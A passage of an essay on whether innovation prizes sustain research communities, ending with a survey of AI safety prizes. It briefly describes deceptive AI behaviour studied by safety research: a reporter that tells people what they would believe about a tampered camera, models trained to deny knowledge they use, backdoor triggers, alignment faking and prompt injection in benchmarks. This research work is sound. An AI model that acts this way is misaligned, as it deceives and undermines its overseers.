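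Funding entrants while they work seems to affect who finishes more than who stays in the field. Most of the robots that completed the Urban Challenge had DARPA funding, though DARPA may have chosen good teams. Harrison could not have worked for decades without the Board's advances, but the team that won the antibiotics prize needed no seed money. None of these payments gave entrants a way to earn a living after the award.

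### Disclosure and the win condition

Disclosure rules mainly affect the shared resources a contest leaves behind. The driving races and the Google Lunar XPRIZE both had a large payer within about 14 months of ending, and both led to new companies. DARPA published its semi-finalists' technical papers, so researchers who had missed the races could start from published methods. The lunar teams guarded their designs, which left newcomers to lunar landers with little to build on. Disclosure rules don't explain all of this difference, because many of the driving teams came from universities and would have published some of their work anyway.

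Two teams in the 2024 ARC Prize allow a closer comparison. MindsAI kept its code private, while the ARChitects, who scored almost as high, published theirs. NVARC built on the published code and won the next year, whereas other teams had to write their own versions of MindsAI's method.

A sponsor's rules stop applying when the contest ends. Many engineers who had traded advice at DARPA's races later worked for rival companies that kept their methods secret. Open data and journals in autonomous driving survived largely because some of the field's researchers stayed in universities.

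A clear win condition is an even poorer guide to what lasts. The Ansari rules were as clear as any in the table, and that contest left the least behind. Galasso, Mitchell and Virag (2018), in a theoretical paper that Challenge Works summarises, offer a reason. In their model, a sponsor can measure some of an invention's qualities in advance but not others, such as ease of manufacture. A team competing only for the prize money has no reason to spend anything on qualities the rules don't measure. The paper favours letting winners keep their patents because the chance to sell the invention gives them a reason to improve those qualities too.

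The Ansari rules covered altitude, capacity and the time between two flights, but not the cost of flying repeatedly, which later caused trouble for Virgin Galactic. Scaled Composites had kept the rights to its technology and had a customer, so under the model it had some reason to consider operating costs. Evidently that reason was too weak, or the problem was too hard to solve in a prototype.

The driving races had equally simple rules but left a lasting research field. One difference is that DARPA could correct the rules between races. The desert course did not test how a robot behaves in traffic, so DARPA added traffic to the next race. A sponsor that plans only one round has to anticipate such gaps beforehand.

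### The follow-on buyer

Of the five features, having a follow-on buyer best matches which communities lasted. The Ansari and Google Lunar contests had the same organiser, and in both, private teams built spacecraft under clear rules and kept their designs. The Google teams lasted longer, even though only the Ansari contest had a winner. NASA began ordering lunar deliveries within months of Google's deadline, while the losing Ansari teams had nobody to sell to.

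The two DARPA robotics contests with the longest records, the driving races and the Robotics Challenge, both ran several rounds, funded some teams and made their tasks harder over time. Google invested in both fields but was far more patient with driverless cars, for which its founders expected an enormous market.

Even where demand is strong, a field needs a buyer that will deal with firms other than the winner and pay enough to cover the cost of the work. The Ansari XPRIZE had strong demand, as Virgin Galactic's long waiting list showed, but all those customers were waiting for one company, which could not fly them cheaply. NASA, by contrast, chose nine firms that could bid for lunar deliveries.

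In three cases, someone funded the work between the last award and the first large orders. Investors can sometimes take a buyer's place, as they did when the Japanese company ispace raised $90 million before NASA's programme existed. Researchers on walking robots continued for about seven years with few commercial customers because universities and institutes employed them. Chronometer makers sold to individual captains during the six decades it took the Navy to equip its ships.

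Some of the pattern also follows from the definitions. A follow-on buyer can be a customer, an employer or a funder, and people rarely do expensive work for ten years unless one of those pays them, so it is unsurprising that every surviving group had a payer. A harder question is whether a sponsor could have identified the buyer in advance. In 1996 space tourism looked like a promising market. DARPA hoped to equip the army when it announced its first race, but the decisive buyer turned out to be a search engine company.

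Cause and effect may also run the other way. If the races persuaded Google that driverless cars were feasible, as DARPA's former director says, Google entered the field partly because the community had succeeded. A contest that produces impressive work will tend to have more survivors and more buyers.

An existing market can also draw inventors away from a prize. Zorina Khan studied a period when inventors had to choose between a prize and a patent. According to Kudymowa and colleagues, she found that people with commercially valuable ideas skipped the prizes, which left sponsors with the weaker inventions. Inventors today can usually have both, so the effect should be smaller. Still, the genomics contest attracted only two teams in an industry with plenty of customers.

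Kudymowa and colleagues found that the literature commonly recommends prizes in two situations, when the goal is clear but the route to it is not, and when the market gives innovators too little reason to act. Sponsors who follow the second recommendation will pick problems without paying customers, which are the problems entrants are most likely to abandon. That makes sense for a sponsor who needs a solution once, but one who also wants a lasting community has to provide a payer or choose a problem for which one is likely to appear soon.

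### What the sponsor can decide

A sponsor can decide how many rounds to hold, when to pay, what entrants must publish and how to define a win, but it has little control over whether a buyer will appear. Davis and Davis (2004) concluded from contests for powered flight, human-powered flight and energy-efficient refrigerators that winning doesn't guarantee a buyer.

Sponsors that need the product themselves have more influence, but they have been slow to use it. Running a contest and buying equipment are separate decisions, often with separate budgets. The British state offered its longitude reward in 1714 but did not begin issuing chronometers generally until 1825. NASA paid for the lander prizes from 2006 to 2009 but did not start its delivery programme until 2018, five years after Armadillo closed.

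A private sponsor can promise to buy the product, as the companies behind Frontier did for carbon removal, but that may cost far more than a prize. Kay also concluded that prizes may need to be combined with purchase commitments or seed funding. He added that a prize is less attractive when it has many rivals, which a sponsor also can't control.

### How little ten contests can prove

If each of the five features were either present or absent, there would be 2⁵ = 32 possible designs. The table has ten contests, and several share a sponsor and most of their design. It is too early to apply the ten-year test to five of the ten.

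That leaves five older contests. Suppose that three of them lasted and that some feature with no effect whatever was present in three of the five. There are ten ways to choose three contests from five, so the useless feature has a one in ten chance of matching the three survivors exactly. With five such features the odds improve:

chance that at least one matches = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent

A perfect match would therefore occur by chance about two times in five, and the real matches are imperfect. The calculation also assumes that somebody picked the features before looking at the results, but anyone who knows that Google hired the driving teams will naturally think to include a column for buyers.

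The selection of contests is also a problem, because all ten attracted enough attention for people to write about them. The table would look the same even if hundreds of forgotten prizes had repeated rounds, grants and waiting buyers but left no lasting community.

### A century of farm machinery trials

Statistical studies avoid some of these problems by using many more prizes. Brunt and colleagues compiled 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from the farm machinery contests that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. The Society announced most prizes a year in advance. Its engineers tested reapers on working farms during the harvest and used a dynamometer to measure how much force each plough needed.

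The researchers matched the entries to British patents and sorted both by type of machine. They checked whether inventors patented more machines of a given type when the Society offered a prize for that type. To judge quality, they looked separately at patents whose owners had paid to renew them, since few people would pay to keep a worthless patent.

A simple comparison could mislead, because the Society might have offered prizes for whatever inventors were already improving. Between 1856 and 1872, however, it followed a fixed three-year rotation: machines for tillage and drainage, then those for growing and harvesting crops, then those for preparing crops and animal feed. Natural cycles of invention are unlikely to have matched this timetable for 17 years. The effects of cash prizes and gold medals were even larger in this period than over the whole century.

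According to Challenge Works, doubling the number of awards brought in 33 percent more entrants. In one version of the analysis that Kudymowa and colleagues cite, each additional medal was associated with 8 percent more patents. Medals had a stronger effect than money, and the gold medal drew the most entrants.

Modern sponsors should be careful with that last result, because the Society offered only 16 gold medals in the period and its cash prizes covered, on average, about a third of the price of a single machine. The study shows that a prestigious medal can be worth more than a small cash prize, but not how a medal compares with $10 million.

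The medal was also worth money indirectly. Almost nine million people attended the shows between 1853 and 1939, and manufacturers used the Society's approval as advertising. A gold medal increased B, the value of later business in the entrant's calculation, but only because farmers were already buying machinery.

The contests seem to have produced additional inventions rather than drawing inventors away from other machines. Inventors were not significantly more likely to switch to a category when the Society announced a prize in it. Patenting also rose among agricultural inventors who never entered, and Brunt and colleagues infer from this that everyone learned from the prizes which problems were important.

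Manufacturers may also have delayed their patents until prize years, which a test for switching would not detect. Patents by entrants peaked in the year of the show. A manufacturer with a finished plough might have waited for the plough trials before patenting and showing it, which would raise the patent count in prize years without adding any inventions over the full cycle. Brunt and colleagues argue that British application dates follow the date of invention closely, but the rotation gave manufacturers a clear reason to wait.

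The study's main limitation as evidence about lasting communities is that it measures patents around the time of each show. The Society kept holding contests and farmers kept buying, so inventors never had to decide whether to continue without contests or customers. Repeating the contests had diminishing returns. By the 1870s progress had levelled off in some categories, and the Society partly blamed the rotation and abandoned it.

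### Why people entered the Automotive XPRIZE

Fiona Murray and colleagues found a similar mix of motives in a much larger modern prize. The Progressive Automotive XPRIZE offered $10 million for cars that could be manufactured commercially and could travel more than 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. According to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012), 111 teams entered 136 vehicles, mostly with money from members, friends and family. Three teams each spent more than they could have won.

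The researchers interviewed teams, organisers and sponsors, watched the main events and surveyed entrants several times during the contest. Many entrants said they wanted publicity, new markets or fun, and that winning was not an important motive.

The contest was also hard to define and expensive to run. The organisers had planned one class of vehicle and one race, but ended up with two classes and two extra races. Murray said governments recognise that making grants takes whole agencies, "but they think that prizes come for free".

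This was a close study of one contest, with no comparison group. It was done while the contest was running, so it is better evidence of why people entered than of whether they stayed. Publicity and fun are good reasons to enter, but they largely disappear when the events stop. Entrants seeking new markets had more reason to continue.

### Recognition prizes and the work around them

Research on recognition prizes has larger samples and follows fields for longer. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) studied about 400 scientific prizes, including the Nobel, that committees awarded some 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They matched each prizewinning topic with five others that had grown in the same way over the previous decade, then compared what happened next. Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study* reports the differences after ten years:

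| | Prizewinning topics compared with their matches |
| --- | --- |
| Papers | 40% more |
| Citations per year | 33% more |
| Scientists who stayed | 55% more |
| New entrants | 37% more |
| Highly cited scientists who joined | 47% more |

This study comes closest to measuring whether people stay in a field and whether newcomers join. The researchers also examined almost 3,000 topics funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Prizewinning topics received no more NIH money than the matched topics, before or after the award, so extra NIH grants do not explain the growth.

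Matching on past growth cannot remove every difference, though. The experts on prize committees may recognise that a topic is about to grow before its publication figures show it. In that case, some of the growth would have happened without the prize. The effect was larger when the prizewinning work was recent, which fits both the explanation that prizes cause growth and the explanation that committees foresee it.

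Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart, in *Status Spillovers*, found what looks like the opposite. They studied biomedical scientists appointed as Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators, a prestigious award that comes with generous research funding. They used expert-assigned keywords to identify existing papers on subjects close to the winners' work. After the announcements, those papers lost a substantial share of their citations compared with similar papers in other areas. Other scientists also tended to avoid the winner's subject and work on something else.

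Both findings can be true, because one concerns a whole topic and the other concerns individual articles near a winner. Take an invented topic with one prizewinning article and nine neighbours:

citations before = 20 + (9 × 10) = 110

citations after = 60 + (9 × 8) = 132

A topic and its average article can both gain 20 percent even when nine of its ten articles each lose 20 percent. New papers would add to the topic's growth without helping the older articles. The awards also differ. Researchers may see a prize for a discovery as a sign of an opening, while a large research budget for one scientist shows rivals that they will face a strong competitor.

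The studies also agree about newer work. Uzzi, quoted in Physics World, explains that a prize for recent research makes people expect a boom, but if the work is ten years old, they may think they have missed the best opportunities. Reschke and colleagues found that the losses to neighbours depended on how novel and prominent the area was, and in some cases turned into gains. As Kudymowa and colleagues read the results, the extra attention to the winner made up for the neighbours' losses only in areas with few citations, so a neglected subject has the most to gain from a prize.

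Evidence from recognition prizes applies only indirectly to inducement prizes. A recognition prize rewards a completed success in a field where people already have jobs and funding. An inducement prize often starts without a success to reward or an established field, and it leaves behind many losing teams that have spent their own money. Both kinds of prize bring publicity. The evidence from recognition prizes suggests that publicity can attract scientists to a field and keep them there for ten years when universities can employ them, but it is weak evidence about what publicity can do for rocket companies with no customers.

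### What the reviews conclude

Kudymowa and colleagues found the evidence for recognition prizes stronger than the evidence for inducement prizes, mainly because researchers have studied inducement prizes less. The farm machinery study was the only one they found that tried to establish a causal effect of inducement prizes on innovation itself. They trust its finding of a positive effect, but doubt that its nineteenth-century results apply well to modern technology.

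The review therefore advises against using inducement prizes indiscriminately and against offering millions in prize money. It recommends putting more effort into prestige and visibility, since the consultancy McKinsey found only a weak correlation between the size of a prize and how often people mentioned it online. But the studies it covers disagree about money, and some found that cash increased innovation. The review was deliberately quick, and it describes its advice on design as very tentative.

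Challenge Works has run over 100 prizes and so has more reason to be enthusiastic, but it also says that evidence on cause and additionality is "still emerging". The newest of the four empirical studies it chose to summarise in detail is the 2021 experiment with clinic software. Its claim that prizes create new activity without reducing innovation elsewhere relies on historical data, and the study it summarises on that point is the farm machinery study.

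Sigurdson's study of DARPA's 2005 race, which covered more than 1,600 scientists, is the most relevant to lasting communities. Over the ten years after the race, the number of different coauthors participants had each year rose by 31 percent relative to that of matched colleagues. This result doesn't show how many participants were still working on driverless vehicles.

Challenge Works wants more quantitative studies of modern prizes, but Kudymowa and colleagues doubt that the answers would justify the cost, because each large prize is different and a fair comparison is hard to construct. They are probably right not to expect a general formula. But Sigurdson followed one contest for ten years as part of a doctoral dissertation, which costs far less than a multimillion-dollar purse. A similar study could also record who left the field and who paid those who stayed.

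## What AI safety prizes have left behind

AI safety prizes cost less to enter than most of the contests covered so far, because an entry is usually an essay, a proposed algorithm or a set of test questions rather than a rocket or a robot car. Losing entrants who want to continue mainly need a salary, typically from a university, a non-profit institute or an AI company.

### The AI Alignment Prize

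AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. In November 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev launched a prize for it, with money from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Entrants could submit any technical, philosophical or strategic idea they had recently posted in public. The organisers set no specific problem and chose the entries they found most valuable, so the contest was close to a recognition prize for recent work.

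The first round went better than Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano had hoped. They received more than 40 entries and tripled the planned payout (*Announcement*, 2018). A year later they ended the contest because fewer people were taking part in each round.

| Round | Entries | Awards | Minimum promised | Paid | Paid per entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, Nov–Dec 2017 | 40 | 6 | $5,000 | $15,000 | $375 |
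| 2, Jan–Mar 2018 | 37 | 5 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3, Apr–Jun 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4, Jul–Dec 2018 | 10 | 4 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The AI Alignment Prize paid out $60,000. The AI Alignment Forum's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives a total of $50,000, but its figures for the four rounds and the individual awards both add up to $60,000.

Entries fell by three-quarters even though the payout per entry rose more than fivefold, so shrinking rewards can't explain the decline. Entrants didn't know in advance that the organisers would pay more than the minimum, but the promised money per entry also rose, from $125 in the first round to $1,000 in the last. The odds of winning improved too, from six awards for 40 entries to four for ten.

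The counts are not quite comparable, because Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) counted participants instead of entries in the third round and allowed only one entry per person in the fourth. This would explain the whole drop from 37 to 12 only if the average entrant in the second round had submitted three entries that the organisers counted separately, but at least once they accepted four posts by the same person, Scott Garrabrant, as one entry. The last round was also open for more than five months, compared with about two for the first, so entries per month fell from about 20 to fewer than two.

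One participant argued that the decline should correct itself, because each person who dropped out improved the odds for the rest. That reasoning is correct for someone deciding whether to enter, but the decline did not correct itself.

### What the participants thought had gone wrong

The organisers attributed the early turnout to novelty and thought the prize offered too little money and prestige to keep attracting entrants once the novelty wore off. Slepnev doubted that ten times the money would help, since he expected it to attract mostly bad entries. He would have preferred more prestige but did not know where to get it. A new prize on an internet forum had none of the standing of the farm machinery medals. Judging also took up a lot of the organisers' time.

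Entrants' remarks support the view that money was a minor motive. One said the prize had spurred him to work on alignment. He was confident that the money was not the reason, and said the prize suggested to him that serious researchers wanted ideas from amateurs. Another said that thoughtful comments could be almost more rewarding than cash.

Other participants thought that beginners had become discouraged. In their view, about 30 people who would not otherwise have tried alignment research entered early, saw how polished the winning work was and gave up. This fits Hofstetter and colleagues' finding that people who lose tend to try less hard the next time. It would also explain why nobody came back when the odds improved, since a beginner who thinks all the winners are professionals won't expect to beat them even if there are only ten entries.

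People at universities or research institutes received $25,000 of the $30,000 that the organisers paid in the first two rounds. The first prize in the second round went to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a paper on how learning systems can end up with the wrong goals (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, second *Announcement*, 2018). A reader objected that the paper was 67 pages long and must have been under way before the round began. If so, the prize may have paid for work that would have happened anyway.

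The reply seems to have come from Christiano, since its writer described the prize money as his own. He wanted people doing good alignment work to have plenty of money, and paying only for work the prize had prompted would not achieve that. It would also push every winner to claim that the prize had prompted their work, which nobody could check. He was therefore willing to reward good work that would have been done anyway. That is a reasonable aim for a patron of the field, but it made the contest less attractive to people who needed a reason to start. Several said afterwards that they had stopped paying attention to it.

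Some winners, however, credited the prize. Garrabrant won the first round with a post classifying the ways a measure can fail once people or machines optimise it. He had left it one-fifth written for months and thought he probably would not have finished it without the prize. He also said that writing it started him publishing regularly, and another participant soon worked with him to turn the post into a formal paper.

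Vanessa Kosoy, who won money in three rounds, said that without the prize she probably would not have written her essay on a learning-theoretic approach to alignment, or would have written it much later. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems. The organisers thought the essay explained her research programme more accessibly than earlier writing on the topic. Kosoy already worked on the subject, so the prize did not bring a new person into the field.

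At least one winner, Alexander Turner, was not already a full-time alignment researcher. When he won a prize in the third round, he was a student working on molecule design, and he spent five to ten hours a week on a method for limiting an AI system's side effects. But he had developed the method for an internship application and a statistics course, so he might well have done it without the prize. The internship was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, and he had completed it by January 2019, when the group congratulated him on a second award (CHAI, 2019).

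The contest may have ended too early. One participant argued that paying established researchers looks wasteful only at first, because promising outsiders need time to see that the money is reliable and then to learn enough to compete, which could take more than a year. The organisers announced only one round at a time and stopped after about 14 months, so nobody could have planned a year's work around the contest.

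### Eliciting latent knowledge

In January 2022 Christiano's new organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for work on a much narrower problem, how to make an AI system report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. This is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

Karnofsky (2022), in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, explains the problem with a diamond in a vault. An AI system controls the vault's defences, and people watch through a camera. A clever robber, or the system itself, might tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears safe after it has gone. The puzzle is how to train a system that will admit this:

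1. One model, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a given series of actions. To forecast a faked picture correctly, it presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere inside.
2. A second model, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"
3. People train the reporter on simple cases in which they know the right answer.
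4. Two kinds of reporter get all of these cases right. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor knows. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the camera would believe and says that.
5. When someone fakes the picture, the direct translator says the diamond has gone and the human simulator says it is safe. The training cases gave no reason to prefer one over the other.

Entrants had to propose a training method that would favour the direct translator. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the judges tried to imagine a situation in which each method would fail. They had already published a list of such counterexamples. A proposal that survived all of them won at least $5,000, even if the judges could then think of a new one. The top prize was $50,000, for a promising idea that the organisers had not considered or that took a new idea to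 defeat.

In most contests an extra rival lowers everyone's chances. Here the sum was different:

expected winnings = chance of meeting the standard × $5,000 or more

The number of other entrants is left out because the organisers had not limited the number of prizes. Rivals could still hurt an entrant's chances somewhat, since the organisers might publish a counterexample to a popular idea, which later entrants would have to overcome.

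The contest drew 197 proposals in about six weeks. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000, and the average full prize was about $7,800. More than a quarter of the proposals received money.

Sam Marks received $20,000, the largest award in the first batch, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. He proposed penalising a reporter whose answers do not change smoothly. Suppose a robber covers the camera with a screen showing a film of the diamond. Putting up the screen takes a second in the first robbery and half as long in each later one, until in the tenth it goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. The ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical, so a direct translator describes them in almost the same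 way. A human simulator reports a theft in the first nine and a safe diamond in the tenth, and would be penalised for that jump.

The judges' counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning. An honest reporter would then have to change its answer abruptly and would be wrongly penalized for it.

No entry solved the problem. The organisers said that most proposals explored approaches they had already considered, and that they had underestimated how much entrants' ideas would overlap. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, put the chance of a complete solution at perhaps one in three in a comment on the center's results. The center later built its own work on ELK around a different mathematical problem, how to formalise the assumption that quantities are unrelated until there is a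 reason to think otherwise.

### Why ELK drew a crowd

The ELK contest attracted almost 20 times as many entries as the last round of the AI Alignment Prize, though it paid less per entry ($1,391 versus $2,000). The field had grown since 2018, and a larger total purse is easier to advertise, but the task also suited beginners much better. Karnofsky compared it to making a single move in a game, with several earlier moves to copy. The organisers invited basic questions and offered to tell people whether a rough outline was on the right track. Even so, Karnofsky warned that most people would spend over half their time trying to understand the rules.

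Entrants might also get a job. Karnofsky, who sat on the Alignment Research Center's board, wrote that the contest existed mostly to find people the center might hire. At the time, the center consisted of Christiano and Xu. In the entrant's calculation, *b* was a research salary, which entrants who did well could hope for whether or not their idea eventually worked.

Jacob Hilton, who won money in the first batch, later joined the Alignment Research Center. He was already a researcher at OpenAI when he entered, so the contest may have helped him change employers but didn't bring him into AI. Some other winners were also established researchers, including Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind. Abram Demski and John Maxwell had won money in the AI Alignment Prize and were still working on alignment three or four years later. But Christiano was behind both contests, so their return is weak evidence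 that the community could last without its sponsor.

Marks is the best example of a newcomer who stayed. When he entered, he was a doctoral student in pure mathematics at Harvard. His web page, *Samuel Marks*, lists his subjects as p-adic Hodge theory and prismatic cohomology. That summer he joined MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers whose mentors included people from the Alignment Research Center. After his doctorate he took a research post in machine learning. According to MATS's *Sam Marks*, he now leads a team at Anthropic that works on honesty and on auditing AI systems for hidden problems. In October and November 2025 he published posts on lie detection, auditing tools and secret knowledge in language models.

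He is still working on much the same problem almost five years later, and somebody else pays him. It isn't clear how much of this the prize caused, since a mathematician who spends January writing an alignment proposal is probably already thinking of changing fields. The $20,000 may have mattered mainly as evidence, to him and to MATS, that he was good at alignment work.

### ELK research in 2025 and 2026

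Language model researchers still work on the contest's problem and use its vocabulary. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a project on ELK at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second personality inside a model to reveal what the first one knows, and places itself in a line of research that includes the original ELK report. *MechELK* (2026) looks for the parts of a model that hold a piece of knowledge, tests whether they affect its behaviour, and then extracts the knowledge without retraining the model. It reports finding hidden knowledge in 78.3 percent of cases where the model's stated answer was wrong or evasive.

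Marks also took part in a more direct test, reported in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but would not admit knowing the user's gender. The researchers then tried various ways of extracting the secrets, and the most effective was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue. They released the models and code, so other researchers can test their own methods on the same secrets.

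This problem is much easier than the contest's. Cywiński and colleagues planted each secret themselves, so they could tell when a method worked. The contest's entrants had to handle the worst case, in which nobody can check the answer and the honest reporter may be far more complicated than the dishonest one. Research on ELK seems to have lasted partly because people found versions of the problem that they could test.

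Some of the contest's ideas have also reappeared. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model on judgments from evaluators of varying quality and tells it how good each evaluator is. The trained model is then asked for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. Several entrants in 2022 had suggested something similar. They proposed labelling the training data by how careful the human evaluator had been, then specifying a more careful evaluator than any in the data. The contest's judges objected that a model might learn how the real evaluators behaved and then act unpredictably when asked about one who had never existed. The organisers published the main types of proposal with the reasons they failed, so researchers who want to improve on this method can start from that objection.

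The research passes most of the four tests, but only partly because of the prize. The 2026 papers cite the report that Christiano and his colleagues published in late 2021, before the contest, rather than the winning proposals. The report might have attracted researchers without any prize money. The contest, which drew 197 proposals, surely led more people to read the report closely, but no evidence shows how many of them went on to do research.

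### Inverse scaling and the AI Alignment Awards

The Inverse Scaling Prize, also held in 2022, was a contest to find tasks that language models do worse as they get larger. Such tasks are rare, but they matter for safety because developers usually expect a bigger model to fix a smaller one's mistakes. The organisers tested each entry on models of different sizes. They had $250,000 to award, but judged that no entry deserved one of the larger prizes and gave small prizes to eleven.

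*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains a task called hindsight neglect, in which the model has to classify a bet as worth taking or not. In an invented example, someone takes a bet with an 80 percent chance of winning $50 and a 20 percent chance of losing $30, and loses.

expected value = (0.8 × $50) − (0.2 × $30) = +$34

The model is asked whether a losing bet was worth taking. The right answer is yes, because the odds were good. But the prompt first gives several solved examples in which every good bet happens to win and every bad one loses, so the model may learn to judge bets by their results and answer no. Small models scored at about chance, while larger ones scored below it because they were good enough at detecting patterns to pick up the wrong one.

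Google researchers soon found that on six of the 11 winning tasks, performance recovered in a still larger model. Researchers still study why larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases in which a smaller model that handles images and text had beaten a larger one. One explanation it considers, taken from the Inverse Scaling Prize's results, is that larger models are more easily drawn to plausible wrong answers. Letting the models reason step by step removed much of the effect, but in about a quarter of the cases the smaller model kept a clear lead.

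The AI Alignment Awards, held in 2022 and 2023, returned to written proposals. They offered up to $100,000 for work on two problems. One was how to stop an AI system from learning a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs elsewhere. The other was how to build a capable system that doesn't resist being shut down. The philosopher Elliott Thornley turned the first half of his entry on the shutdown problem into a paper with formal theorems, which gives later researchers precise assumptions to dispute. A contest that attracts one such person may be worth its cost, but a single paper doesn't amount to a research community.

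Red-teaming contests, in which people try to make AI systems misbehave, can draw much larger crowds. One at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023 drew about 2,200 people.

### SafeBench

SafeBench offered prizes for new AI safety benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, opened it in March 2024 with $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, and gave entrants 11 months. Entries had to measure safety separately from general ability, so that a developer could not raise its score just by building a more capable model. Entrants had to publish their data and code unless the material was dangerous.

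The judges looked at how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it and how easy it was to score. According to the Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, a newsletter that also carried the results in April 2025, they chose eight winners from nearly 100 entries:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Prize |
| --- | --- | --- |
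| Cybench | Whether models can solve 40 professional hacking exercises | $50,000 |
| AgentDojo | Whether AI agents obey hostile instructions hidden in the data they read | $50,000 |
| BackdoorLLM | How models respond to secret triggers planted in training | $50,000 |
| CVE-Bench | Whether agents can exploit 40 real flaws in web applications | $20,000 |
| JailBreakV | Whether tricks that defeat text models also work on models that accept images | $20,000 |
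| Poser | Whether researchers can detect a model faking good behaviour from its internals | $20,000 |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | What models know about themselves and their circumstances | $20,000 |
| BioLP-bench | Whether models can find mistakes in biology laboratory instructions | $20,000 |

Cybench is the clearest case of people outside a safety contest adopting a winner's work. The American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic had all used it to evaluate frontier models before the Center for AI Safety announced the winners, so the award can't have caused them to adopt it. These organisations needed tests of hacking ability in any case, and they could use Cybench without paying its developers.

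The entry rules also give reason to doubt that SafeBench led to work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Researchers could submit a paper they had already written, provided they had released the benchmark after the competition opened. JailBreakV appeared in early April 2024, little more than a week after the opening, so its developers must have done nearly all the work beforehand. Others had time to respond to the prize, but benchmark papers were already a good way to build an academic career, so SafeBench probably did more to publicise good benchmarks than to create them.

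Publicity has some value because a benchmark becomes more useful when many people report scores on it. But these benchmarks may not stay useful for long. Cybench will stop distinguishing between the best models once they can all solve its 40 exercises, as happened with the ARC Prize's first two sets of puzzles. AgentDojo, which started with 97 tasks, should be easier to keep current because researchers can add new tasks, attacks and defences.

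### A prize whose sponsor went bankrupt

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered much larger sums for arguments that changed its views on AI. Beckstead, who ran the fund and announced the prize, published his estimate of a 15 percent chance that humanity would lose control of advanced AI and suffer a permanent catastrophe, assuming that AI able to do any human job arrived by 2070. An argument that moved this figure to 7 or 35 percent would earn $500,000, and one that moved it below 3 percent or above 75 percent would earn $1.5 million. The fund offered similar prizes for changing his estimates of when such AI would arrive.

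The thresholds were exact, but the judging was still subjective because the fund had to decide whether an argument had persuaded it. Beckstead recognised this and arranged for a panel of successful forecasters to review some of the entries. The panel could recommend further prizes of $200,000 or more for arguments the fund had wrongly rejected.

He described the contest as one of several "bold and decisive tests of prize-based philanthropy". The fund promised at least six awards, worth $195,000 in total, even if no entry changed its mind. In November FTX went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead then wrote that it was very unlikely anyone would receive a prize. Even entrants who wrote the best essays could therefore get nothing, whereas a grant would have paid them before they did the work.

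Open Philanthropy, another large funder of AI safety research, launched a similar contest in March 2023. It asked for new considerations about when transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be, but set no probability thresholds. Schukraft (2023) reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that six of the 135 submissions won, sharing $225,000. One winning entry argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, and another that AI systems were unlikely to deceive their developers by default. Schukraft adds that the judges did not agree with all the winners' conclusions and that a different panel might reasonably have chosen other entries.

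The later contests drew many more entries than the end of the AI Alignment Prize, but what they paid per entry was not very different:

| Contest | Entries | Paid | Paid per entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Alignment Prize, last round | 10 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| ELK | 197 | $274,000 | $1,391 |
| SafeBench | Nearly 100 | $250,000 | About $2,500 |
| Open Philanthropy's contest | 135 | $225,000 | $1,667 |

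This suggests another explanation for the decline in entries to the AI Alignment Prize. Perhaps people will enter a safety contest until the average reward per entry drops to $1,500 or $2,000, roughly what the work is worth to them. The first two rounds, at about $400 per entry, may have drawn more people than that because the prize was new, and entries then returned to a normal level. One participant said at the time that the last two rounds looked like a reasonable steady state for a prize of that size. This explanation is only a guess, because it rests on four contests, and a benchmark takes far more work than an essay. If it is right, though, the organisers gave up on a contest that was working about as well as its budget allowed.

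Open Philanthropy said the best recent challenge to its views on AI came from outside its own contest. It gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 recognition prize for a tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters had debated the risks of human extinction. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but in December 2022, two months after the tournament ended, it had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's research over the next three years. Those grants paid for people to keep working and were worth 28 times as much as the six contest awards combined.

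## How a safety prize could be designed to last

None of the safety prizes in the previous section paid more than a few hundred thousand dollars. Several people have since proposed larger prizes, and they disagree mainly about what a sponsor could reward without relying on somebody's opinion.

### What to offer a prize for

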